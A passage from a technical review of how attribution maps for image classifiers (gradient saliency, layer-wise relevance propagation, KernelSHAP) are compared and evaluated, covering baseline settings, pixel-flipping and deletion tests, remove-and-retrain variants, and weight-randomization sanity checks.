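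Practice varies across the six papers, though six are too few to show how common each choice is. Five use some form of LRP, but two of those use only a version for transformers. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) includes LRP too. Four use the plain gradient. KernelSHAP is the least common, with only two papers running it. Two others run GradientSHAP, which never hides a region, so their "SHAP" results are not comparable with those from KernelSHAP.

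Older comparisons also used substitutes. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested gradient×input partly to represent LRP. Gradient×input accurately represents LRP with the 0-rule in a ReLU network, but not with the γ-rule or the z+ rule.

### Reasons for including them

Authors most often cite popularity as the reason. Guo and colleagues describe the 14 methods they compare as widely adopted, and Clark and colleagues describe their five as popular. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) attribute the prominence of LRP and related methods to their faithfulness and efficiency.

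Researchers also say they include these methods to make their results comparable with earlier work. Clark and colleagues ran LRP with the parameters from the 2019 study that found the horse watermark, to test that study's conclusion. Gu and colleagues followed the protocol of three earlier papers on searching for important regions. Comparability is a good reason to keep a baseline even if it performs badly, but only if the settings also stay the same.

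Nishankar and colleagues chose methods from four families: those that use gradients, weight the network's last feature maps, use attention, or hide parts of the image. Saliency maps, layer-wise relevance propagation and KernelSHAP often appear together, probably for a similar reason, since they also work in different ways. Saliency maps use gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score backwards through the network, and KernelSHAP hides regions of the image.

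Available software probably also affects which methods are compared, although authors tend to mention it only as a setup detail. Guo and colleagues took all 14 methods from Captum, a library of explanation methods. *Playing the Network Backward* also used Zennit, a library for LRP, and the SHAP package supplies KernelSHAP. Software limitations can also keep a method out of a comparison. Nishankar and colleagues report that Captum's LRP does not support parts of the newer networks in their benchmark.

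None of the three methods needs a training run, which is probably also part of their appeal. Su and Luo do state this as an advantage of their own method. They left ViT-Shapley, a learned estimator of Shapley values, out of their results tables. It needs about 19 hours of training per dataset, and they say it could not scale to 1,000 classes.

Comparisons may also include these methods because they are mathematically well defined, though this is again an inference. *Playing the Network Backward* proves that its game reproduces gradients and the αβ-rule exactly, and such a proof requires precise formulas. This reason is weaker when a paper doesn't name its LRP rule.

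### Access and running time

The methods differ in how much access to the classifier they need and how many times they run it. *Playing the Network Backward* reports the times below for one image on ViT-B/16 with one GPU.

| | Gradient saliency | LRP | KernelSHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access needed | Gradient of the class score | Weights and activations of every layer, and a rule for each type of layer | Outputs only |
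| Passes per image | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward per coalition |
| Seconds per image | 0.02 | 0.08 | 6.71 |

KernelSHAP is the only one of the three that can explain a classifier whose owner returns scores but keeps the network private. It is also by far the slowest if it samples enough coalitions. With 2,208 coalitions, it took roughly 300 times as long as the gradient. On DeiT, another Vision Transformer, Guo and colleagues report 69 milliseconds for KernelSHAP and 11 for the gradient, only about six times as long, because they sampled just ten coalitions.

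LRP can also use a lot of memory. Su and Luo note that the transformer version has to store relevance scores at every layer. Their own method ran 8.4 times faster.

### How a baseline becomes weak by accident

Researchers usually know their own method much better than the methods they compare it with, and a few ordinary decisions can make a baseline perform worse than it could.

The easiest mistake with KernelSHAP is to use too few coalitions. Even with the constraint on the sum of the scores, ten coalitions can determine the scores of at most 11 regions. DeiT normally cuts an image into 196 patches. If each patch is a region, the constraint leaves 195 scores free, and ten coalitions leave 185 of those undetermined.

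KernelSHAP's strong performance in some of Guo and colleagues' results is therefore surprising. They ranked 15 methods on each of ten faithfulness measures and averaged the ranks, so the best possible score is 1. OCT is a dataset of retinal scans, and EfficientNet is a CNN.

| Dataset and model | DeepFaith | Saliency | LRP | KernelSHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OCT, ResNet-50 | 4.1 | 12.8 | 5.4 | 12.1 |
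| OCT, EfficientNet | 2.9 | 11.0 | 4.5 | 10.9 |
| OCT, DeiT | 3.4 | 13.2 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.3 | 10.6 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 4.4 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet, DeiT | 4.4 | 10.7 | 10.2 | 7.0 |

KernelSHAP ranked second on OCT with DeiT but close to last on OCT with ResNet-50. With only ten samples, it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the models and how much to chance. LRP ranked second or third on all four CNN tasks, so it was a strong baseline there. Saliency, the plain gradient, ranked near the bottom throughout, which suggests that beating it alone is weak evidence for a new method.

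The comparison also favours DeepFaith because Guo and colleagues chose its training maps using the same ten faithfulness measures they later used to compare it with the 14 baselines. They generated the maps with those baselines and kept only the maps that did well on the measures. None of the baselines had been selected or trained for those measures.

The most consequential detail a paper can omit about LRP is which rule it used, because the choice of rule can reverse an experiment's conclusion. Clark and colleagues repeated their watermark experiment with the pixel values reversed, so that 1 stood for the darkest shade and 0 for the brightest. The photographs looked the same, and the networks classified them about as well as before. Adding the bright watermark still raised the relative importance of that area under the αβ-rule, but lowered it under the ε-rule. The ε-rule's result is consistent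 with its close relationship to gradient×input, which assigns little importance to pixels with values near zero.

Superpixels are too coarse for tests that score individual pixels. If 80 equal superpixels divide a 224 by 224 image, each has about 627 pixels with identical scores. Suppose an object covers 300 pixels of one superpixel. Even if KernelSHAP correctly puts its whole score on that superpixel, only 48% falls on the object. In a test that removes the top 5% of pixels, the map only determines which four superpixels are removed first, and the order of the pixels inside each one is arbitrary.

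The same coarseness can also inflate KernelSHAP's scores. In the pointing game, a map succeeds if its highest-scoring pixel is on the object. A KernelSHAP map has hundreds of pixels tied for highest, and *Playing the Network Backward* counted a success if any of them was on the object. KernelSHAP led that test with 96.1%, but lost the lead when the researchers picked one of the tied pixels at random.

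Taking absolute values can also make an accurate map appear inaccurate. Suppose three regions contribute 5, −4 and 3 to a class score of 4, and a map reports these contributions exactly. If a tester removes the two highest-scoring regions, 5 and 3, the class score falls to −4. If the tester takes absolute values first, the two highest-scoring regions are the ones that contributed 5 and −4, and removing them lowers the class score only from 4 to 3.

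Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values of every map and rescale them to between 0 and 1, so that differences in scale between methods do not affect the results. Taking absolute values does not change a gradient saliency map, which is already unsigned, but it removes the signs from LRP and SHAP maps. This is reasonable for finding where a network is sensitive, but not for finding what supports the class.

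### How much the settings matter

Bansal and colleagues measured how much attribution maps change with the methods' settings. They tested seven methods, including the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. The classifiers were two ordinary CNNs and two robust versions trained to ignore small adversarial changes to the pixels. They changed one setting at a time and compared each new map with the default map. They also recorded how much the maps' accuracy varied, as measured by localization, deletion and insertion. Insertion, the reverse of deletion, starts from a blank image and reveals the highest-scoring pixels first.

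Some settings caused up to ten times as much variation in accuracy as others. Even changing the random seed could change a LIME map, as it can with KernelSHAP. The plain gradient has no such settings, which is an advantage for a baseline, although researchers still have to choose how to combine its colour channels.

Bansal and colleagues add that average accuracy over a dataset does not reveal this sensitivity. Errors in individual maps can largely cancel in an average. A results table may therefore be more stable than the example maps beside it, and a single unflattering map from a baseline deserves more suspicion than the baseline's average score.

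They also found a reason not to tune a method by how its maps look. As SmoothGrad averaged over a larger number of noisy copies, its maps for an ordinary ResNet-50 became up to 1.4 times as similar to the plain gradients of the robust version, even though the two classifiers are quite different, with ImageNet accuracies of 75.6% and 56.3%. The smoother maps looked better but hid part of the difference between the classifiers.

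Pahde and colleagues write that researchers using LRP and related methods often neglect the search for good parameters, which can lead to poor explanations. The search space is large because the γ-rule needs a value of γ for every layer. Trying three values in each of 13 convolutional layers would give about 1.6 million combinations.

LRP maps can also depend on how a developer has written the network. Many CNNs use batch normalization, which helps training by rescaling and shifting each layer's outputs. After training, the scale and shift are fixed, so a developer can merge them into the previous layer without changing the network's outputs. Pahde and colleagues call this kind of restructuring canonization.

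Layer-wise relevance propagation can assign relevance differently for the same function, depending on whether batch normalization is merged into the preceding layer. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron, giving 2, and batch normalization multiplies this by −1 and adds 3, giving 1. If the software passes relevance through batch normalization unchanged, as some does, the z+ rule gives all the relevance to the first input, because only its contribution is positive. After the merge, the contributions are −3 and 1, plus a bias of 3. The output is still 1, but the z+ rule now gives all the relevance to the second input. The gradient and KernelSHAP avoid this problem because they depend only on the function the network computes.

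Pahde and colleagues tested canonization on four families of CNN. For ImageNet, they used 50 random classes with up to 640 images each, and measured faithfulness, localization, robustness to small changes in the image, the complexity of the maps, and the response to a change of class. Canonization generally helped in all four families, but how much it helped depended on the property measured. They used the same measures to search for better parameters, so the choice of measure affects which version of LRP counts as best.

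Clark and colleagues chose not to do such a search and kept the default settings, partly for consistency with the 2019 study. They also argue that researchers can't usually tune a method with annotations of the right answer, because real applications seldom have them. A method tuned to highlight annotated lesions, for example, may miss other evidence that the model uses.

This is a good objection to tuning for localization. It applies less to tuning for faithfulness on a separate set of images, which requires only the classifier. Default settings are appropriate for testing what most users would get, but they are a poor basis for claiming that a new method is better than LRP, particularly if the new method's developers have tuned it. *Playing the Network Backward* is fairer in this respect because it tuned every method with adjustable settings.

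### What a paper needs to report

Another researcher can reproduce a baseline only if the paper states every choice that could change its map. These three methods involve fairly few such choices.

| Method | What to report |
| --- | --- |
| Gradient saliency | Whether the map keeps signs, and how it combines the colour channels |
| LRP | The rule and its parameters for each layer, the treatment of biases, and any canonization |
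| KernelSHAP | The segmentation and number of regions, the reference input, the number of coalitions, how the software samples them, and the random seed |
| All three | The trained network and its input encoding, the class, the use of the class score or probability, the software version, and any rescaling or absolute values |

A paper that gives parameter values may still leave out other details. Guo and colleagues list ε and γ for LRP, but their list omits which layers use them. *Playing the Network Backward* gives two details that KernelSHAP needs, the number of superpixels and the formula for the number of samples.

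The paper also has to describe the test, including the reference input, because changing that input changed the rankings in experiments by Picard and colleagues. If the researchers tuned anything, they should report which settings they tried for each method, which images they used, and which measure they used to pick the best settings. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether the new method won because it was better or because its developers spent more effort tuning it.

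## Removing pixels to test a map

Pixel flipping tests a map by replacing its highest-scoring pixels first. If the map is faithful, the class score should fall quickly. Bach and colleagues introduced the test together with LRP. They used images whose pixels were either on or off, so replacing a pixel meant flipping it.

### An early comparison of saliency and LRP

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) extended the test to colour photographs and compared gradient saliency maps, LRP and deconvolution. Deconvolution also passes a signal back from the class score, but at each ReLU it discards negative values, whereas gradient saliency blocks the signal at units that were inactive.

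The photographs came from ImageNet and from two collections of scenes, SUN397 and MIT Places, with 5,040 images from each. A CNN trained on ImageNet classified the first set, and a CNN trained on MIT Places classified both sets of scenes. For each map, the procedure was:

1. Divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, each covering about 0.16% of the image.
2. Rank the squares by the map's scores.
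3. Fill the highest-ranked square with random values and record the new class score.
4. Continue down the ranking for 100 squares, which replaces 15.7% of the image.
5. Repeat the process ten times with new random values, to reduce the effect of chance.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average fall in the class score over all steps, including step zero:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_k [f(x₀) − f(x_k)], with k running from 0 to L

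Here x_k is the image after k replacements, and the result is averaged over all images. If the class score goes from 10 to 6 to 5 in two steps, the AOPC is (0 + 4 + 5)/3 = 3. A larger AOPC indicates a better map.

LRP had the largest AOPC on all three datasets. The ε-rule did slightly better than the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1, though Samek and colleagues had not tuned either rule and expected them to perform similarly after tuning. Deconvolution came second and gradient saliency last. On SUN397, gradient saliency did worse than removing squares in random order, but on MIT Places, with the same network, it did better than random order at first. The researchers suggest that SUN397 images differ from the network's training images, so its gradients are less informative for them.

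The team had also developed LRP and anticipated the objection that the test favours it. They reply that the test assumes only that a good map ranks regions by relevance, not that it satisfies conservation. That seems right, but filling a square with random colours is a large change, so the test is still closer to what LRP measures than to what a gradient measures.

AOPC also depends on the network and the images. When the researchers trained a CNN on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the AOPC of its maps rose with its accuracy. All the methods scored closer to random order on the two scene datasets than on ImageNet, because a cluttered scene has evidence for its class almost everywhere. AOPCs from different papers can therefore be compared only if the papers used the same network and images.

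### Deletion, insertion and Faithfulness Correlation

Many later tests are variants of the same idea. Guo and colleagues write ten of them in a common notation, including the three below.

**Deletion** removes pixels from the image, highest score first, and takes the area under the curve of the class probability. Lower is better.

**Insertion** starts from a reference input, such as a blurred image, and reveals the original image's pixels in the same order. The score is also the area under the curve, but higher is better.

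**Faithfulness Correlation**, which they credit to Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), removes sets of pixels chosen without regard to the map. For each set I, it compares the sum of the attribution scores in the set with the fall in the network's output:

FC = correlation between Σ_{i in I} s_i and f(x) − f(x without I), taken over many sets I

Guo and colleagues used the Pearson correlation, which measures how close two quantities are to a straight-line relationship. It lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better. For each ImageNet image, they used 50 sets of 3,136 pixels, each covering one sixteenth of the image.

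The deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the scores. If a map's scores are 5, 4 and 0, changing them to 500, 4 and 0 doesn't affect either result. It does affect Faithfulness Correlation, which therefore comes closer to testing the sizes of LRP and KernelSHAP scores.

### A reversal on the three-pixel network

The class scores below come from pixel flipping on the three-pixel network, with the highest-scoring pixels replaced first. They start at 3, the score of the untouched image, and each later number is the score after replacing one more pixel.

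| Map | Order of removal | Replacing by 0 | Replacing by 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency (0, 3, 1) | x2, x3, x1 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 2, 2 |
| LRP, 0-rule (0, 3, 0) | x2, then x1 and x3 tied | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 2, 2 |
| KernelSHAP, reference 0 (1, 2, 0) | x2, x1, x3 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 2, 2 |
| LRP, z+ rule (2, 1, 0) | x1, x2, x3 | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 2 |

The two tests use the same network, image and maps, and differ only in the replacement value. When the value is 0, the z+ rule comes last, with an AOPC of 2 compared with 2.25 for the other three maps. When the value is 1, it comes first, with 0.75 compared with 0.5. Pixel x2 already has the value 1, so replacing it with 1 changes nothing, and the first step has no effect for the three maps that rank x2 first.

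Picard and colleagues found that rankings on real photographs also depend on the replacement value. Samek and colleagues chose random values because they considered a region relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. This avoids relying on one colour, but random noise is itself unusual in a photograph.

Deletion and insertion tests can also rank the maps differently when both use the same replacement value. If insertion starts from three black pixels, KernelSHAP's order gives class scores of 0, 1, 3 and 3 (average 1.75), the z+ rule's order gives 0, 0, 3 and 3 (average 1.5), and saliency's gives 0, 1, 1 and 3 (average 1.25). Saliency therefore ranks above the z+ rule in the deletion test but below it in the insertion test.

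Faithfulness Correlation separates maps that pixel flipping cannot. Suppose each set contains a single pixel. Setting x1, x2 or x3 to 0 lowers the class score by 2, 3 or 0 respectively, while setting it to 1 lowers the score by 1, 0 or 1. The correlations are:

| Map | Replacing by 0 | Replacing by 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency | 0.50 | −0.94 |
| LRP, 0-rule | 0.76 | −1.00 |
| KernelSHAP, reference 0 | 0.98 | −0.87 |
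| LRP, z+ rule | 0.65 | 0.00 |

KernelSHAP is now clearly ahead of the other maps when the replacement value is 0. But the z+ rule still ranks first when the value is 1, so using the sizes of the scores does not stop the ranking from depending on the replacement value.

### Retraining on the altered images

A photograph with a tenth of its pixels painted grey is unlike anything in the training set. If the class score falls, the network may have lost evidence it needed, or it may handle such images badly. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information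 a network needs was still in the images.

Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), therefore works as follows:

1. Train a network and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

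A larger fall in accuracy means a better score for the method. Hooker and colleagues ran ROAR on ImageNet and on datasets of food and bird photographs, with five training runs for each altered dataset. As controls, they included one map of random scores and one made with an edge filter.

Three methods did worse than random scores on every dataset and at every level of removal: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference input to the image. All three had appeared to work without retraining. Plain SmoothGrad did no better. The two clear successes were SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients.

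The result for the plain gradient is less damaging to Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps than it may look, because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the signed gradient. This put pixels with large negative gradients at the bottom of the ranking, whereas a saliency map puts them near the top. Hooker and colleagues also tried squaring the gradients, which orders the values within a colour channel the same way as taking absolute values. Squared gradients did only slightly better than random scores.

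ROAR takes a very large amount of compute. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets, half of them for a companion test that keeps the highest-scoring pixels, and training five networks on each takes 2,700 runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs, three for each of eight methods at five levels, and used CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have taken too much compute.

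Hooker and colleagues tested neither LRP nor KernelSHAP, and they warn against generalizing their results to other methods. Testing KernelSHAP would take especially long because ROAR needs a map for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that KernelSHAP takes 6.7 seconds per image for a Vision Transformer, and at that rate the maps alone would take about 100 days on one GPU.

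### Retraining tests a different model

The retrained network has the same architecture as the original, but it is not the network that the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels contain the same information.

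Retraining the network after removing pixels can give a correct map a low score. Suppose every zebra photograph has two watermarks and the network relies only on the left one. A map that highlights the left watermark is faithful, but a network trained without that watermark can learn to use the right one and be just as accurate. Hooker and colleagues remove different fractions of the pixels partly for this reason, since accuracy should drop sharply once all the redundant pixels are gone.

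"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" uses artificial data to show how far the original and retrained models can differ. Each example has 16 features that share a strong noise term, and only the first four also contain a weak signal about the label. When the other 12 were removed first, which the paper defines as the worst possible order, accuracy fell quickly without retraining. With retraining, it held until the four signal features began to be removed. The paper concludes that the test without retraining wrongly rewards a bad ranking.

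But the original model probably does rely on those 12 features. They let it estimate the common noise and subtract it from the features with the signal, so removing them breaks the subtraction. A retrained model can learn to cancel the noise using only the four signal features. If so, the fast drop correctly shows that the original model depends on the 12 features, while the flat curve shows that the data lets a retrained model do without them. Faithfulness concerns the original model, so the example supports ROAR less than it seems to.

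*GANMEX* (2020) similarly distinguishes AOPC, which measures one particular model, from ROAR, which is more an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. ROAR is useful for choosing which pixels a camera or scanner needs to record, for instance, but it is weaker evidence about why a particular trained network classified a photograph as a zebra.

### ROAR rewards blurry maps

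*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found an early sign of another problem: smoothing a map can improve its ROAR score. The paper's method did slightly worse on ROAR than two methods with smoother maps, but performed similarly to them once the researchers smoothed its maps too.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this systematically. They began with two control maps on a dataset of bird photographs. One removes random single pixels and the other removes one random rectangle of the same total area. Neither uses the network, but the retrained accuracies are very different:

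| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| Random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

A network can recover much of what a missing pixel showed from the pixels around it, but it can't do this for the middle of a large rectangle. Any method that produces compact patches therefore has an advantage, whether or not the patches are in the right place. Random rectangles are a much harder control than random pixels, and beating only random pixels is weak evidence that a method finds the pixels that matter to the network.

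Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps, using only the maps themselves. The data processing inequality implies that this cannot add information about the network. They made 81 comparisons across nine kinds of map, three datasets and three levels of removal. A Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of them, and a filter that replaces each score with the highest one nearby improved it in 74. Among unblurred maps, a measure of the removed area's jaggedness accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy, depending on the dataset and level of removal.

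They also prove that a map containing no information about the model can get a better ROAR score than one that does. Suppose an image has two pixels and the label always equals the first. One method highlights whichever pixel its model uses, so it sometimes highlights the second. Another ignores the model and always highlights the first. The second method gets the better ROAR score because the pixel removed is always the one that determines the label.

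These results are strong evidence against reading a ROAR ranking as a ranking of faithfulness, but they do not show that every improvement from blurring is spurious. Blurring adds no information to a map, but it may make the map better at locating an important region, just as averaging a noisy measurement with its neighbours often brings it closer to the truth. Song and colleagues also count how often scores improved, and some of the improvements were small. They recommend reporting the jaggedness of the maps alongside the ROAR score.

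The bias may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well. Hooker and colleagues observed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image. None of their control maps was a compact patch.

### Filling the gaps and reversing the order

In 2022, Rong and colleagues identified another weakness of retraining, which is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If a map marks each zebra exactly, removing those pixels leaves a grey zebra-shaped hole that a retrained network can learn to recognize. Accuracy then stays high, and the map scores badly because it is precise.

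Remove and debias (ROAD) makes removed pixels harder to notice by noisy imputation, which estimates each one from its neighbours and adds a little noise. This keeps the altered images closer to ordinary photographs, but it also restores some of what the test is meant to remove. If a removed pixel lies between neighbours with values of 0.50 and 0.52, the fill will be about 0.51, which is probably close to the original. Removing a map's highest-scoring pixels therefore takes almost nothing from the image if they are scattered, but removes a whole region if they form one compact patch.

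That may be why blurry maps still score better when the removed pixels are imputed. In the ROAD version of Song and colleagues' experiment, the Gaussian blur improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons and the maximum filter in 76, slightly more than with ROAR.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) try to separate the effect of the order in which pixels are removed from the effect of how they are hidden. They combine a run that removes the most relevant pixels first with one that removes the least relevant first. With a good map, the class score should fall quickly in the first run and slowly in the second. A replacement value that harms the network in general should affect both runs. This method requires twice as many network evaluations.

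For the three-pixel network, we can subtract the average class score when the highest-scoring pixels are removed first from the average when the lowest-scoring pixels are removed first. With a replacement value of 0, this difference is 1 for KernelSHAP and 0.5 for the z+ rule. With a replacement value of 1, it is −0.25 for KernelSHAP and 0 for the z+ rule, so the ranking of the two methods still reverses. A three-input network is a harsh test because a single pixel that equals the replacement value is a third of the image. Such matches may be rarer in a photograph, but a white animal would have the same effect if removed pixels were replaced with white.

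### Fine-tuning once on random masks

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, try to get the benefit of retraining without training on the maps. They fine-tune the network once on images with random pixels or patches removed, up to a share β of the image. The network learns to handle missing pixels, and their positions cannot reveal the class because they are chosen at random rather than with an attribution method. They use the same fine-tuned network for every method in the comparison.

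The test then removes a random part of the map's top s pixels, and never more than the network saw during fine-tuning. If the image has n pixels and the tester wants to remove a fraction α of the top s, the fraction actually removed is:

α⁺ = min(α, β · n / s)

In a 224 by 224 image with β = 0.1, the test can remove at most about 5,000 pixels. If a map's explanation covers 10,000 pixels and the tester wants to remove 80% of them, the test removes only about 50%. The score is the fall in accuracy, averaged over random choices of which pixels to remove. For a second score, the test removes pixels from the rest of the image, which should change accuracy little if the map is good.

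To check the test itself, Zheng and colleagues degraded an attribution method in steps by adding random changes to its output, which gave them a series of methods whose correct order they knew in advance. They report that F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier measures on images, text and time series. They also found that the ordinary removal test sometimes scored completely random maps above maps that matched the known answer.

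This check is more informative than most because it compares a test's results with a known order. It relies on the original method being faithful, since adding noise to a useless map would not make it worse.

F-Fidelity takes much less computation than ROAR, but it also tests a network other than the original. Fine-tuning on masked images may make the network rely on more of the image, and a map of the original would then look worse than it is. Because F-Fidelity limits how many pixels are removed, it can't measure the effect of removing a large explanation completely. The pattern of missing pixels is also not fully random. Pixels drawn from one compact patch leave a denser gap than pixels drawn from the whole image, so some of the mismatch with the training images may remain.

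| Test | Network it tests | Extra training | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel flipping | The original | None | Altered images are unlike the training images |
| ROAR | New ones | Several runs per method and level | Measures the data as much as the network |
| F-Fidelity | A fine-tuned copy | Once per network | Limits how much it can remove |

### Do these tests favour methods that hide regions?

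KernelSHAP hides parts of the image much as a deletion test does, which could give it an advantage over gradients and LRP. On the three-pixel network the advantage is large when the method and the test use the same reference value, and it disappears when they don't. The table gives the Faithfulness Correlation of the two KernelSHAP maps, again with single-pixel sets:

| KernelSHAP map | Test replaces by 0 | Test replaces by 1 |
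| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference 0: (1, 2, 0) | 0.98 | −0.87 |
| Reference 1: (0.5, 0, 0.5) | −0.76 | 1.00 |

Each map scores perfectly or nearly so when the test replaces pixels with that map's own reference input, and very poorly when it uses the other's. Giving KernelSHAP a black reference input and then deleting pixels by painting them black therefore favours it. This may be legitimate if the question is what happens when regions turn black, but it is weak evidence that KernelSHAP is more faithful in general. Using a different replacement in the test, or several, would reduce the advantage.

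Using the same reference input for KernelSHAP and the deletion test doesn't guarantee KernelSHAP a good deletion score, because KernelSHAP averages over many combinations of visible regions, while deletion follows a single sequence of removals. A method that searched directly for the sequence that makes the classifier's score fall fastest would, by construction, do at least as well on the test as any other method. We therefore learn less from a method's win on a test the more closely its procedure resembles that test.

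Methods that hide parts of the image do not consistently score best. In Guo and colleagues' ImageNet results for EfficientNet, LIME, which is one of these methods, has the best insertion score. But occlusion, which slides a patch over the image, has one of the worst deletion scores (0.360, compared with 0.138 for LRP; lower is better).

### Recent results on CNNs

Guo and colleagues' averaged ranks favoured LRP on CNNs, but their scores on the three measures defined above are less uniform. These are for ImageNet:

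| Network and measure | Saliency | LRP | KernelSHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, deletion (lower is better) | 0.115 | 0.096 | 0.164 |
| ResNet-50, insertion (higher is better) | 0.365 | 0.450 | 0.435 |
| ResNet-50, Faithfulness Correlation | 0.006 | 0.036 | −0.015 |
| EfficientNet, deletion | 0.283 | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| EfficientNet, insertion | 0.423 | 0.506 | 0.554 |
| EfficientNet, Faithfulness Correlation | −0.016 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

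LRP is the best of the three in every row except insertion on EfficientNet, where KernelSHAP leads. On the retinal scans, LRP beats the other two on all three measures with both networks. With ResNet-50, for example, its insertion score is 0.932, compared with 0.734 for KernelSHAP and 0.675 for saliency.

DeepFaith has better insertion scores than LRP on ImageNet, at 0.577 for ResNet-50 and 0.525 for EfficientNet. Its deletion scores are worse than LRP's, at 0.106 and 0.174.

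On ResNet-50, saliency does better than KernelSHAP on deletion but worse on insertion. KernelSHAP's scores are based on only ten samples per image. The comparison has no control map, so it is hard to tell whether a deletion score of 0.115 is good for this network or whether a random rectangle would do as well.

The Faithfulness Correlations are all close to zero, even for DeepFaith, which reaches only 0.031 and 0.021. This may be partly because the sets are large. If the 3,136 pixels in each set are scattered at random, every set contains about a sixteenth of the object and a sixteenth of the background. The sums of the attribution scores then barely differ between sets, which leaves little variation to correlate with the fall in output. Differences of 0.03 on this measure are weak grounds for preferring a method.

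*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* reports a deletion test on ResNet-18. The test makes 100 noisy copies of the image and computes a map for each. A pixel is certified if it is among the top-scoring pixels in enough of the maps. The test then sets the certified pixels to zero, starting with the most important, and records the network's confidence in the correct class.

Among pixel-level maps, those from LRP and RISE led to the steepest fall in the network's confidence after the first deletion. RISE hides parts of the image with 6,000 random masks and averages the network's outputs over them. LRP doesn't hide any part of the image, so its strong result cannot come from resembling the deletion test. The LRP maps used the ε-rule in the fully connected layers, the z+ rule in most of the convolutional layers and the z^B rule in the first, so the result applies to that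 combination of rules.

The gradient was probably at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to faithfulness. Gradient maps change so much under noise that almost none of their pixels could be certified. The test deletes only certified pixels, so it had fewer of the gradient's pixels to delete, and we should expect a smaller fall in confidence. The experiment also used only 100 images that the networks had classified with high confidence, and did not include KernelSHAP.

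The same paper shows that a steep fall in confidence can mean little. The researchers computed maps at the network's last convolutional layer and enlarged them to the size of the image. Deleting the pixels that the gradient map ranked highest lowered confidence sharply, but the gradient maps located the right object no better than chance and had almost the same grid-like pattern for every image. The researchers conclude that deleting a grid of pixels disrupts the network wherever the object is. They could have measured that disruption directly by deleting pixels using a control map with the same grid, made without the network.

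## Tests in which the right answer is known

A deletion test shows that a network's output changed, but not whether missing evidence caused the change. Some researchers therefore use cases where they already know something a correct map must do. They reset the network's weights and expect the map to change, or prevent a region from affecting the class score and expect the map to assign that region zero. They also train networks to rely on a planted cue and check whether the map marks it.

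### Resetting the weights

A network with random weights has lost everything it learned, so its map of an image should differ from the trained network's map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test called cascading randomization:

1. Compute a map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers.
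3. Compute the map again and measure how similar it is to the first.
4. Reset the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reset Inception v3 in 17 blocks and also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Resetting one layer at a time gave similar results.

They used four measures of similarity. Two are rank correlations, one computed on the signed scores and the other on their absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two maps by their averages, variances and covariance. The last measure correlates histograms of the edge directions in the two maps.

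The plain gradient passed because its maps changed when the weights did. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed on any network. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later found a bug that had exaggerated this failure, but guided backpropagation also failed in their tests.

For gradient×input, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the correlation of absolute values stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after many blocks had been reset. The outline came from the photograph, since the image's structure also dominated the product when Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients, especially when most pixels were zero. The same should apply to LRP with the 0-rule, which equals gradient×input in ReLU networks, but Adebayo and colleagues tested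 neither LRP nor KernelSHAP.

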